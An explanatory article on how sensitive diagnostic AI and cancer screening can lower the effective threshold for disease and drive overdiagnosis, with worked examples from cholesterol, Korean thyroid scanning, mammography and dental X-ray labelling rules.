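# How sensitive diagnostic AI can change what gets treated as disease

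## Diagnosis, overdiagnosis and the threshold for treatment

Diagnostic AI is software that reads a medical image or test result and marks signs of disease. Radiologists use it on mammograms (breast X-rays), gastroenterologists on live colonoscopy video, and dentists on X-rays of the teeth. A clinician usually still makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, but the software changes how much the clinician notices. Some of the additional findings are very small, such as a faint shadow between two molars or a polyp three millimetres across.

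Earlier detection can do a great deal of good. Doust, Treadwell and Bell (2021), in *Widening Disease Definitions*, count cervical screening and the treatment of raised blood pressure among its successes. But clinicians built their treatment habits on the abnormalities they could see unaided. If software shows them milder ones and their habits don't change, they will treat more people, for milder disease, without any committee having decided that they should. How often this happens is an empirical question, and some evidence points the other way. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it predates AI and comes from long arguments over screening and how to define common diseases.

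### Drawing a line on a continuum

Many diseases have no natural threshold. Blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol vary smoothly across a population, and a panel of experts chooses the level at which a person is diagnosed.

Lowering the threshold for high cholesterol has greatly increased the number of people who have the condition. Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, in *Changing The Rules*, recall a medical-school textbook that reserved treatment for total cholesterol above 300 mg/dl. By the mid-1990s, large American health organisations had settled on 240. In 1998, a randomised trial tested treatment in people whose cholesterol was considered normal at the time, and lowered their average from 228 to 184. Over five years, about 5% of the untreated group had a heart attack or another major coronary event, against 3% of the treated group, so treating 100 people helped about 2 of them. The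 threshold then dropped to 200, and 42 million more Americans met the definition of high cholesterol. Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, attribute the change to professional societies rather than to the trial. The two accounts are compatible, since a trial result changes who is diagnosed only when an organisation adopts it in its guidelines.

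The jump was so large because the cutoff moved towards the middle of the distribution, where more people are. *The Impact of Definitions of Disease on Overdiagnosis* (Tikkinen, Halme and colleagues, 2025) uses American survey data from 2017 to 2020 to estimate how many adults each cholesterol cutoff would label as having high cholesterol. A cutoff of 240 labels 10% of adults, 220 labels 20%, 200 labels 35%, and 180 labels more than half. Lowering the cutoff by a sixth, from 240 to 200, therefore multiplies the number of patients by three and a half. Welch and colleagues describe the same pattern in diabetes and osteoporosis, where mild abnormality is common and severe abnormality is rare.

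Newly included patients also have less to gain. A treatment that cuts a risk by a fixed fraction removes little when the risk is small, while, as Bandovas and colleagues note, its side effects stay roughly constant. *Clinical dichotomania* (Llewelyn, 2023) shows this with a trial that tested whether the drug irbesartan kept patients with diabetes from developing kidney disease within two years. The patients leaked small amounts of albumin, a blood protein, into their urine. Among those leaking less than 80 micrograms a minute, 10 of 134 on placebo developed kidney disease, compared with 10 of 264 on the drug. Above that level, the counts were 20 of 62 and 19 of 111. By those figures, about 27 of the milder patients must take the drug for one to benefit, compared with about 7 of the more severe. These estimates are imprecise because the trial had only 59 cases of kidney disease. Even so, 36%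 of the patients were in the mildest band, where hardly any developed the disease, and a doctor quoting the trial's average result would have overstated the benefit to every one of them.

### What accuracy figures count

Sensitivity is the share of people (or teeth, or other sites) with an abnormality that a test or piece of software correctly flags. Specificity is the share without the abnormality that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged findings that are truly present. All three depend on a reference standard, the judgement or test that settles what was really there, such as a tissue sample or a panel of experts.

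If software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% examines 1,000 tooth surfaces, 50 of them decayed, it flags 40 of the decayed surfaces and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore 40 out of 135, or about 30%. In a group of patients with 200 decayed surfaces in 1,000, the same software has a positive predictive value of 67%, because the value depends on how common decay is as well as on the software's accuracy.

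None of these figures measures whether a true finding matters. Of the 40 correctly flagged surfaces, 25 may never have gone on to trouble the patient, but each counts as a success. *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* (Moynihan, Henry and Moons, 2014) argues that diagnostic studies usually measure how well a test separates disease from no disease, and seldom how well it identifies the stages that matter clinically. A detector can therefore improve on every accuracy measure even if most of the additional disease it finds is harmless.

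Diagnostic tests can lead to false positives, overdiagnosis and overtreatment, which people often confuse. A false positive is a report of an abnormality that is absent, as when software marks decay in a sound tooth. Overdiagnosis is a correct diagnosis of an abnormality that would never have harmed the person. Overtreatment is treatment whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. A dentist overtreats by drilling a sound tooth because of a false positive, or by drilling a real but shallow lesion that fluoride would have halted. Overtreatment can also happen without any diagnostic problem, as when a doctor correctly identifies a cold and prescribes antibiotics. If a doctor finds a harmless tumour and only monitors it, the patient has been overdiagnosed but, so far, not overtreated.

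One of Welch's patients was a 74-year-old man whose routine blood test showed mildly raised sugar. Further tests confirmed diabetes, and Welch prescribed a standard dose of a drug that lowers blood sugar. Six months later the man's blood sugar fell too low, and he blacked out on the motorway and broke his neck. Welch never restarted the drug. At 90 the man had no complications of diabetes, and Welch counts him as a case of overdiagnosis.

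Overdiagnosis can rarely be shown in a named person. The evidence in this case exists only because treatment stopped and the patient lived another sixteen years. Carter, Degeling and colleagues argue in *A definition and ethical evaluation of overdiagnosis* that it can be seen almost exclusively in populations. Suppose screening finds early breast cancer in two women and each has a mastectomy. Without treatment, one might have died of the cancer and the other of a heart attack years before the tumour caused any symptom, but nobody can tell which is which. Researchers can, however, observe that a screening programme raises the number of early cancers found without lowering the number of late ones.

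Carter and colleagues also argue that a diagnosis is correct when the relevant professional community accepts it as correct, and that communities revise their standards. Before a community has agreed on a standard for a new technology, it may therefore be impossible to tell overdiagnosis from false positives. This matters particularly for detection software, because when a program marks a shadow fainter than any dentist would have identified, the choice of reference standard determines whether the mark is an error or a discovery.

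### Two routes to overdiagnosis

In *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, Carter, Rogers and colleagues complain that people use "overdiagnosis" both for this narrow problem and as a general label for everything excessive in medicine. In *Getting clearer on overdiagnosis*, Rogers and Mintzker (2016) distinguish two causes of the narrow problem.

Misclassification overdiagnosis results from where the diagnostic threshold is set. One example is chronic kidney disease, which doctors diagnose from a measured level of kidney function. Kidney function declines with normal ageing, and Bandovas and colleagues report that the current definition includes around half of older people, many of whom will never have a related problem. In principle, the remedy is to change the threshold.

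Maldetection overdiagnosis arises even where a gold-standard test exists, because that test cannot separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. In thyroid cancer, for example, a pathologist can confirm that a two-millimetre tumour is cancer and still not know whether it will ever grow. Changing the definition of the disease would not solve this. Doctors would need a better way to predict the course of small tumours, or a reason to leave some of them alone and watch.

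The two kinds of overdiagnosis overlap, as Rogers and Mintzker accept, and diagnostic AI can contribute to both. Software that reports ever smaller tumours increases the number of cases whose course nobody can predict. If its developers set it to mark ever fainter changes along a continuum, it lowers the threshold for diagnosis in practice.

### The treatment threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the standard answer to how sure a clinician should be before treating in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate the derivation in *The threshold model revisited* (2018).

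Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, meaning how much better off that person is with treatment than without. Let H be the net harm of treating someone who does not have it. Treating everyone with probability p yields an expected gain of p × B from the sick and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H from the well. Treatment is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

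p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm on average. With B = 9 and H = 1, it is 1/10, or 10%. Among 100 people who each have a 10% chance of disease, treatment gives 9 units of benefit to each of 10 sick people and 1 unit of harm to each of 90 well people, so the total benefit and total harm are both 90 units.

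The threshold for treatment depends on values as well as facts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold implies that the benefit of extensive surgery for a patient with cancer is 19 times the harm of unnecessary extensive surgery, while a 40% threshold implies that it is 1.5 times. These clinicians could therefore choose different operations for the same patient even if they agreed on her probability of cancer.

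The formula covers only the choice between treating and not treating. When a further test is available, Pauker and Kassirer's full scheme uses two thresholds. Clinicians withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat above the upper one. Neither version includes payment for treatment, because B and H measure benefit and harm to the patient.

Mild disease changes B. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of serious harm from a disease and injures 1 in every 100 people who take it, sick or well, and suppose patients weigh both harms equally. How sure the clinician should be then depends on how dangerous the disease is if left alone:

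| Risk of serious harm if a sick person goes untreated | Harms prevented per 100 sick people treated | Net benefit B, after 1 injury per 100 | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 4% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row even a certain diagnosis does not justify treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues reach the same boundary by different reasoning. They point out that doctors define many diseases by the events that treatment should prevent, so the usual formula counts those events twice. They propose taking the diagnosis as certain and asking whether the untreated risk exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of risk it removes. With the figures above, that threshold is 1% divided by one half, or 2%. Their version suits small lesions well, because when the software is plainly right that a lesion exists, the remaining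 question is what the lesion will do. Milder findings call for a higher treatment threshold, and a clinician who applies the old one to them will overtreat even if they read every image correctly.

### How the line moves while the definition stands still

According to *Potential Consequences of Changing Disease Classifications* (2020), what counts as a disease can change through a new formal definition, new tests, or a shift in the implicit threshold that clinicians apply. Only a new definition leaves a formal record of the change. Doust and colleagues' example of a new definition is an American guideline that lowered the threshold for high blood pressure to 130/80, which raised the share of adults with the condition from 37% to 49%. Their example of a new test is three-dimensional mammography, which raised the cancer detection rate among screened women from 0.64% to 0.88% without changing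 the definition of breast cancer. For the implicit threshold they cite autism, where the difference in symptoms between diagnosed children and comparison groups shrank between 1990 and 2020. The autism example is less clear-cut, because psychiatrists also rewrote the formal criteria several times, and Bandovas and colleagues attribute much of the rise in diagnoses to those revisions.

The effective disease threshold can be defined as the mildest abnormality that clinicians treat in practice, regardless of the written definition of the disease. It depends on how often they detect an abnormality of a given severity and how often they treat it once detected. The product of these two rates is the share of abnormalities of that severity that end in treatment.

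In an invented example, dentists working unaided notice 30% of early lesions and drill half of those, so 15% of early lesions are filled. If software raises the share they notice to 80% and they still drill half, 40% of early lesions are filled, more than two and a half times the old rate. Treatment of deep cavities hardly changes, because dentists were already finding and filling nearly all of them. The guideline is also unchanged, and each dentist can truthfully report the same habits. To keep filling only 15% of early lesions, dentists would have to drill about 19% of those they notice instead of 50%.

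Tikkinen and colleagues mention AI only briefly, as something that may add to overdiagnosis. The arithmetic makes this concern reasonable but doesn't settle it. The detection rate depends on the score above which the model marks a finding, and a high threshold may add few mild lesions. The treatment rate can also fall if clinicians respond to the extra findings by waiting, or if the software shows that a lesion is shallower than they feared.

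### Tooth decay, breast cancer and bowel polyps

Three conditions supply most of the evidence on how this works out, and they differ in how tightly treatment follows detection.

Tooth decay begins when acid from mouth bacteria dissolves mineral out of the enamel, the hard outer layer of the tooth. An enamel lesion is decay that has gone no deeper, and it can often be halted without drilling. Early dentin decay has reached only the outer part of the dentin, the softer layer beneath the enamel, while advanced dentin decay extends towards the nerve and has usually opened a cavity. Treatment follows a similar scale. Non-invasive care means fluoride, better cleaning and less sugar. Micro-invasive care seals the lesion or soaks it with liquid resin, removing a few thousandths of a millimetre of surface in the process. Invasive treatment, such as a filling or crown, removes tooth tissue that does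 not grow back. Dentists generally agree about the two ends of the scale but disagree about lesions near the border between enamel and dentin, which are also the hardest to see on an X-ray.

In ductal carcinoma in situ, cells that look cancerous under the microscope remain inside a milk duct, while invasive cancer has grown through the duct wall and can spread. Some in situ disease would never become invasive, but no test reliably identifies which, so surgeons usually remove it, often with radiotherapy afterwards. Invasive cancers can also be overdiagnosed. Yaffe and Mainprize (2022), in *Overdetection of Breast Cancer*, distinguish tumours that grow too slowly to matter from tumours that would have become apparent had the woman not died of something else first. They think the total is well below the estimate that Canada's task force on preventive care has used. The opposite failure is the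 interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier image, and some grew quickly between screens.

Bowel polyps are growths on the lining of the large bowel. Most never turn into cancer, but most bowel cancers start in one type of polyp, the adenoma, and typically take many years to develop. A diminutive polyp measures five millimetres or less. An advanced adenoma measures at least ten millimetres or has worrying features under the microscope. The endoscopist normally removes a polyp within minutes of seeing it, which leaves little time to reconsider treatment. Removing a tiny polyp carries a small risk of bleeding and a very small risk of perforation. The longer-lasting effect is often on follow-up, because guidelines use the number and size of a patient's adenomas to set the date of the next colonoscopy.

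## What screening programmes showed before AI

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. Doctors have done it for decades with increasingly sensitive instruments, so its history shows what happens when detection improves faster than judgement about what to treat. Some programmes have prevented many deaths, but in South Korea, thyroid scanning multiplied the number of people diagnosed with thyroid cancer and had no visible effect on deaths.

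### The reservoir of silent disease

Pathologists often find undiagnosed cancers in people who died of something else. Epidemiologists call these cases a reservoir. LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, pooled autopsies of 2,302 people with no known disease of the thyroid, the hormone-producing gland at the front of the neck. Papillary cancer, the most common and usually the slowest-growing type, was present in 14.0% of the women and 10.8% of the men, a difference that could be due to chance. But American doctors diagnose small papillary cancers more than four times as often in women as in men, while thyroid cancer kills men and women at almost the same rate. LeClair and colleagues attribute the difference in diagnoses to women seeing doctors more often, and to doctors looking for thyroid cancer more often in women because they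 learned at medical school that it is mainly a women's disease.

The reservoir of undiagnosed cancer is much larger in some organs than in others. Uozaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in the Hidden Burden of Cancer in an Autopsy-Based Study*, used a national registry of autopsies reported by Japanese pathologists. Among women aged 50 to 54, 1.7% had an undiagnosed thyroid cancer, about 60 times the share of women that age diagnosed with it in a year. Among men aged 75 to 79, 4.5% had an undiagnosed prostate cancer, about seven times the yearly rate of diagnosis. Undiagnosed bowel cancers amounted to only about one year's worth of diagnoses. A more sensitive thyroid scan could therefore find far more undiagnosed cancer than a more sensitive test for bowel cancer, leaving polyps aside.

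These figures also depend on how thoroughly the pathologist examines the tissue. Japanese pathologists usually examined a single slice of the prostate and found silent cancer in 2.8% of autopsies, whereas researchers who cut the gland into many thin slices have found it in 20% to 40%. Some silent cancers are dangerous. About 7% of those in the Japanese registry had already spread, including more than a quarter of the pancreatic cancers.

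### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer-screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but many clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a neck scan as an extra, for which patients paid $30 to $50 themselves, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Many women had the scan when they came for breast screening, as *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* describes. At ten large hospitals, the number of thyroid scans almost doubled between 2001 and 2004, and the number of ultrasound-guided needle biopsies almost quadrupled. The country had no guideline of its own on which thyroid lumps to investigate until 2010, when a new one recommended a needle biopsy for lumps above 5 millimetres. The usual advice was to leave anything under a centimetre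 alone.

The fullest account of the new cases comes from Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, who reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients sampled from the national cancer registry. Between 1999 and 2008 the yearly rate of diagnosis rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Adding up their figures by tumour size gives this pattern:

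| Tumour size | New cases per 100,000, 1999 | New cases per 100,000, 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 1.2 | 23.9 | 20-fold |
| 10 to 20 mm | 1.6 | 11.3 | 7-fold |
| 20 to 30 mm | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9-fold |
| 30 mm or more | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4-fold |

Large tumours became slightly more common, and cancers that had spread to distant organs did not become rarer. If the scans had mostly been catching dangerous tumours early, large tumours should eventually have become rarer.

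Scanning probably explains more of the rise than the two-thirds attributed to screening in the medical records. Nearly a fifth is attributed to patients who had come in with symptoms, but scans had probably found most of those tumours too. The typical tumour in that group measured 9 millimetres in 2008, against 20 in 1999, and Park and colleagues point out that patients and doctors could hardly have noticed so many tumours of that size by touch. Cancers that had spread into nearby tissue or lymph nodes rose eightfold, but this may not reflect a rise in serious disease, because Korean patients at that stage were as likely to be alive five years later as other people of their age.

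Thyroid cancer diagnoses in Korea kept rising until 2012. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, reported that the rate of diagnosis among adults rose from 46.6 per 100,000 in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012. The disease killed between 300 and 400 Koreans each year from 2006 to 2015.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the epidemic was real by comparing income groups. By 2014, 26% of adults in the richest fifth of the population reported a thyroid screen in the previous two years, compared with 12% in the poorest fifth. The richest fifth also had far more thyroid cancer, with 148 cases per 100,000 in 2012 compared with 85 in the poorest fifth. A real epidemic among the rich should have killed more of them, but they were, if anything, less likely to die of thyroid cancer. Lung cancer and stroke,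 which screening was not inflating, were more common among the poor. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that overdiagnosis accounted for about 90% of thyroid cancers in Korean women between 2003 and 2007, according to ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic*.

About 93% of these patients had surgery, according to Kang and colleagues. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) brought the episode to international attention. According to The ASCO Post's report of the paper's figures, surgeons removed the whole gland in roughly two-thirds of patients, who then needed replacement hormone for life. Among more than 15,000 surgical patients in the same report, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a failure of the small neighbouring glands that control calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Kang and colleagues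 counted people who needed care for either problem between one month and one year after surgery, and found 14 to 20 for every 100 new cancer cases, depending on the year.

Some patients died from the surgery. MinnPost (2014) reported two deaths per 1,000 thyroid operations. At that rate, about 80 of the roughly 41,000 Koreans who had the surgery in 2012 would have died from it. Thyroid cancer itself killed between 300 and 400 Koreans that year. The actual number of surgical deaths was probably lower than 80, because the typical patient was a woman in her forties.

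In 2014 a group of Korean doctors campaigned publicly against routine thyroid screening. Within a year thyroid operations had fallen by 35%, and by 2015 the rate of diagnosis was down to 63.5 per 100,000. Doctors had also started to reserve needle biopsy for suspicious lumps above one centimetre, according to Korea Biomedical Review. This drop is perhaps the best evidence that screening caused the earlier rise, since an epidemic due to radiation or diet would not have shrunk by nearly half in three years. The number of new patients later rose again, from about 25,000 in 2015 to 35,440 in 2023 (the 2023 figure is from *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*).

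### How survival improves when nobody lives longer

Thyroid cancer patients had very high survival rates throughout the Korean boom. For cancers that had not reached distant organs, five-year relative survival, which compares patients with the general population, slightly exceeded 100%. People who pay for health checks tend to be healthier than average, so a group of cancer patients can outlive the general population. Screening also raises survival figures in two other ways, neither of which requires anyone to live longer.

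Lead time is the interval between when screening finds a cancer and when it would otherwise have been found. Suppose a woman has a breast tumour that would produce a lump at 67 and kill her at 70. If the lump leads to her diagnosis, she survives for three years after it. If a mammogram finds the tumour at 63 and treatment makes no difference, she still dies at 70, but she has survived for seven years after diagnosis and counts as a five-year survivor. Her lead time is four years, during which she knows she has cancer.

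Survival rates also rise when screening adds harmless cases. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 cancers and 50 of the patients die within five years, so survival is 50%. A more sensitive scan then finds 100 further tumours that would never have hurt anyone. There are now 200 patients and the same 50 deaths, so survival has risen to 75%. No patient lives longer, and 100 people have had a cancer diagnosis, and usually an operation, without benefit. Neither effect changes the number of deaths per head of population, so researchers trust that measure more than survival.

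The same arithmetic works in reverse when screening falls. With fewer harmless cancers diagnosed, the death rate among patients can rise even if no more people die of the disease. This matters for a recent argument that Korea has cut screening too far. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients. There were 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years among patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors may now be overlooking some high-risk patients.

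Much of that rise would have happened anyway. Diagnoses fell by about 45% from their peak, and the cases no longer diagnosed were mostly harmless. With deaths unchanged, that alone would raise the death rate among patients about 1.8 times. Follow-up also ended in December 2019, so patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed only for their first year or two, when the most aggressive thyroid cancers kill, while those diagnosed in 2013 were followed for six or seven years. Kim and colleagues also compared deaths within one year of diagnosis, which removes the follow-up problem, and still found more after 2015 than at the peak. But the loss of harmless cases still affects that comparison, and the later patients did about as badly as those diagnosed between 2005 and 2011. Kim and colleagues also report that thyroid cancer deaths per head of population kept falling into the late 2010s. That is reassuring,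 but not conclusive, because thyroid cancer usually grows slowly and a missed case may take many years to kill.

### Three ways to count overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis in Korea was so common that even crude comparisons revealed it. For most cancers, it is a modest excess among many useful diagnoses, and researchers disagree about how to estimate it.

The cleanest way to estimate overdiagnosis is with a randomised trial. Suppose that by the time screening ends, doctors have diagnosed 500 cancers in the screened group and 400 in an unscreened group of the same size. Some of the extra 100 are early diagnoses, and the unscreened group should catch up on these as its tumours start to cause symptoms. If the totals ten years later are 900 and 860, lead time accounts for 60 of the extra cancers, and the remaining 40 are overdiagnosed.

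A trial can measure overdiagnosis by the lasting excess of cancers in the screened group only if nobody screens the comparison group afterwards. Many trials offered those women mammograms once the trial ended, which led to overdiagnosis among them too and erased the excess. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* cites a review of eight mammography trials in which the excess persisted for many years where the comparison group was never offered screening and disappeared where it was.

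Even when researchers agree on the number of overdiagnosed cancers, the percentage depends on which cancers they divide it by. In the invented trial, the 40 overdiagnosed cancers are 4% of all cancers diagnosed in the screened group by the end of follow-up, and 8% of the 500 diagnosed during the screening period. If mammograms found 320 of those 500, the 40 are 12.5% of the screen-detected cancers.

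A second method compares cancer rates before and after a country starts screening, or between regions with and without it. It can use data from millions of people, but researchers have to estimate how many cancers there would have been without screening. Breast cancer was becoming more common in many countries for other reasons, and researchers who underestimate that trend will count part of it as overdiagnosis. Stopping the count too soon also inflates the estimate, because cancers that screening only found earlier are then counted as overdiagnosed.

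The third method is modelling. Researchers use the pattern of cancers found at screening and between screens to estimate how long tumours go without causing symptoms. They then use life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age, to estimate how many women would have died of something else before their tumour caused symptoms. The weakness is that several assumptions about tumour growth can fit the same data equally well.

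### How much breast cancer is overdiagnosed

Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, built a model of this third kind from the records of 35,986 American women, who had 82,677 mammograms and 718 breast cancers in total. They estimated that if women have a mammogram every two years from 50 to 74, 15.4% of the cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 26.5%.

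That figure has two parts. Tumours that would never have progressed account for 6.1 percentage points, but the range runs from almost zero to 20, so how common they are is very uncertain. The other 9.3 points come from growing tumours in women who would have died of another cause first. This part is firmer because it depends mainly on ordinary death rates and on how long tumours grow without causing symptoms, which the model estimates at 6.6 years on average. Deaths from other causes also explain why overdiagnosis rises so much with age, from an estimated 11.5% of cancers detected at a first screen at 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74.

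Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues (2022), in *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme*, estimated a much lower rate of overdiagnosis for England, 3.7% of screen-detected cancers. They compared the screening histories of 57,493 women with breast cancer and 105,653 without it. From these they estimated that by the age of 77 there would be about 9,700 cancers per 100,000 women who attended every screen and about 9,440 per 100,000 who attended none. Overdiagnosis is the small difference between these two totals, so a small correction to either one changes it greatly.

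Blyuss and colleagues made one such correction. Women whose last mammogram was more than nine years earlier still had about 5% more breast cancer than women who had never attended. An old mammogram cannot detect new tumours, so the researchers concluded that women who accept screening have a slightly higher risk to start with. Without the correction, their estimate is 9.5%. The correction is reasonable, but the 5% figure could lie anywhere from roughly zero to 11%, and the final estimate anywhere from 0.8% to 17.4%.

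Other estimates are higher. The UK's independent review of breast screening used randomised trials to estimate that 11% of all cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening were overdiagnosed. The percentage would be higher if it counted only screen-detected cancers. A review of trends in five national programmes, also cited in the Catalan paper, estimated overdiagnosis of invasive cancer at 35%. Published estimates range from 0% to 54%.

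Differences in method account for much of this spread. Ryser and colleagues note that studies of excess cases generally give far higher results than models based on lead time, and that the excess-case approach overestimates overdiagnosis unless conditions are unusually good. The 35% figure therefore deserves less weight than the trial-based 11%. Differences between the programmes also contribute. England invites women every three years and stops at about 70, whereas Ryser and colleagues modelled screening to 74, and overdiagnosis is most common at those later ages. The American and English ranges overlap between 9% and 17%, and the evidence is not good enough to say much more than that. Trials of AI in mammography face the same difficulty.

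### The benefit on the other side

Unlike Korean thyroid scanning, mammography reduces deaths from the cancer it screens for. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that randomised trials and population studies show a reduction of about 20% to 30% in breast cancer deaths. EUROSCREEN, a European research group, estimates that if 1,000 women have a mammogram every two years from about age 50 to 69, screening prevents seven to nine breast cancer deaths by age 79, and four extra women are diagnosed with breast cancer.

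*Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, a cohort study, finds a less favourable balance, estimating 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each breast cancer death avoided by the age of 85. Most women would probably still accept that exchange, since a death is much worse than unnecessary treatment, but the harm and the benefit fall on different women.

Prostate cancer has a larger reservoir of undetected disease, and screening for it leads to more extra diagnoses for each death prevented. The European Randomised Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 to a group that was offered regular blood tests for prostate-specific antigen or a group that was not. The prostate makes this protein, and its level often rises when a tumour is present. After 23 years of follow-up, reported in 2025, men in the screening group were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer.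 For every 1,000 men invited, there were about 2 fewer deaths from prostate cancer and 27 more diagnoses, or roughly 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. Nearly all of those extra cases are probably overdiagnosis, because little lead time remains after 23 years.

The harm to those men depends on what their doctors do next. Many doctors now offer men with low-risk tumours regular checks, and operate only if the tumour grows. This approach has been harder to establish for small thyroid cancers. When Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York offered patients the choice of waiting and having repeat scans, few chose it. Welch was not surprised, and told The ASCO Post, "It is always hard once you say someone has cancer."

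## How training labels decide what counts as a lesion

A Korean doctor reading a thyroid scan decided on the spot whether a lump needed a biopsy. With detection software, other people made part of that decision months or years earlier, when they marked the images used to train the model. The model learns whatever pattern best reproduces those marks, not a programmed definition of tooth decay or cancer. The choice of readers and the rule for combining their marks can therefore change what counts as disease. Dental X-rays are a good example because dentists disagree so much about early decay.

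### From X-rays to a definition

*AI-Dentify* (Pérez de Frutos, Helland and colleagues, 2024) describes how six dental clinicians labeled 13,887 bitewings from a Norwegian health survey. Bitewings are X-rays that show the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth, and they are the usual way to look for decay between those teeth. The clinicians drew boxes around the lesions they saw and graded each lesion by depth. More than one clinician read most of the images.

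A program then merged each group of overlapping boxes into one box and gave it the grade that most of them carried, or the more severe grade if there was a tie. A clinician who had looked at the same spot and seen nothing drew no box, so that judgment didn't affect the grade. The researchers also dropped 4,565 images, about a third of the total, because they contained a lesion that a clinician couldn't grade. This made the training data cleaner but removed many of the doubtful cases that dentists face in practice.

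The model gives each possible lesion a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. Suppose a fraction q of shadows with a certain appearance are labelled "decay". With cross-entropy, a common measure of error, the average penalty for giving them a score s is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s = q. The ideal score is therefore how often that kind of shadow is labelled decay.

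A model can even learn one person's labelling habits. Tichý, Kunt and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs*, tested a model trained on 3,989 bitewings, all labelled by the same dentist. That dentist and seven others also marked the 100 new bitewings used in the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's boxes overlapped with its labeller's at 0.70, and with the other dentists' at 0.27 to 0.62. The model marked 256 lesions, its labeller marked 269, and one of the other dentists marked 425. A model trained on that last dentist's labels would presumably mark far more decay.

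### Combining the marks

Most developers use several readers and need a rule for when they disagree. Cantu, Gehrung and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting caries lesions of different radiographic extension on bitewings using deep learning*, chose the most inclusive one, the union rule. Four dentists coloured in the decay they saw on 3,686 bitewings from Berlin, and a pixel counted as decay if any of them had coloured it. This rule can make the labelled lesions deeper as well as more numerous. If three dentists stop their outline at the edge of the enamel and the fourth continues into the dentin, the label continues into the dentin.

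Pearl, an American company whose software marks findings on dental X-rays, used a stricter rule to test its Second Opinion product for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A finding counted only if at least three of four experts had marked it independently, according to the clearance summary on the website of Innolitics. Overjet, a competitor, used labels from three dentists, with an oral radiologist settling their disagreements, according to the summary posted by the FDA (2023). Some researchers mix the methods. In *Generalizability of Deep Learning Models for Caries Detection*, a senior reviewer first corrected the marks of three dentists, and the researchers then took the union of the corrected marks.

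The rule matters most for faint shadows. Suppose each of four dentists has a 40% chance of marking a particular shadow, and they decide independently. The chance that all four pass over it is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so under the union rule it counts as decay 87% of the time. The chance that at least three mark it is 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 + 0.4⁴, or 18%. The same calculation for other shadows gives:

| Chance that one dentist marks the shadow | Decay if any of four mark it | Decay if two of three mark it | Decay if three of four mark it |
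|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 87% | 35% | 18% |
| 70% | 99% | 78% | 65% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

The rules hardly differ for an obvious cavity. For the 40% shadow, a model trained on union labels should learn a score near 0.87, and a model trained on three-of-four labels should learn a score near 0.18. If both models mark anything above 0.5, only the first will mark this shadow, even though the same four dentists labelled the same images for both.

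An arbiter can have even more influence. If three dentists each have a 40% chance of calling a shadow decay, they will split over it 72% of the time. If a radiologist settles those disputes and calls 80% of the disputed shadows decay, 64% of all such shadows end up with the label. If the radiologist calls only 10% of them decay, 14% do.

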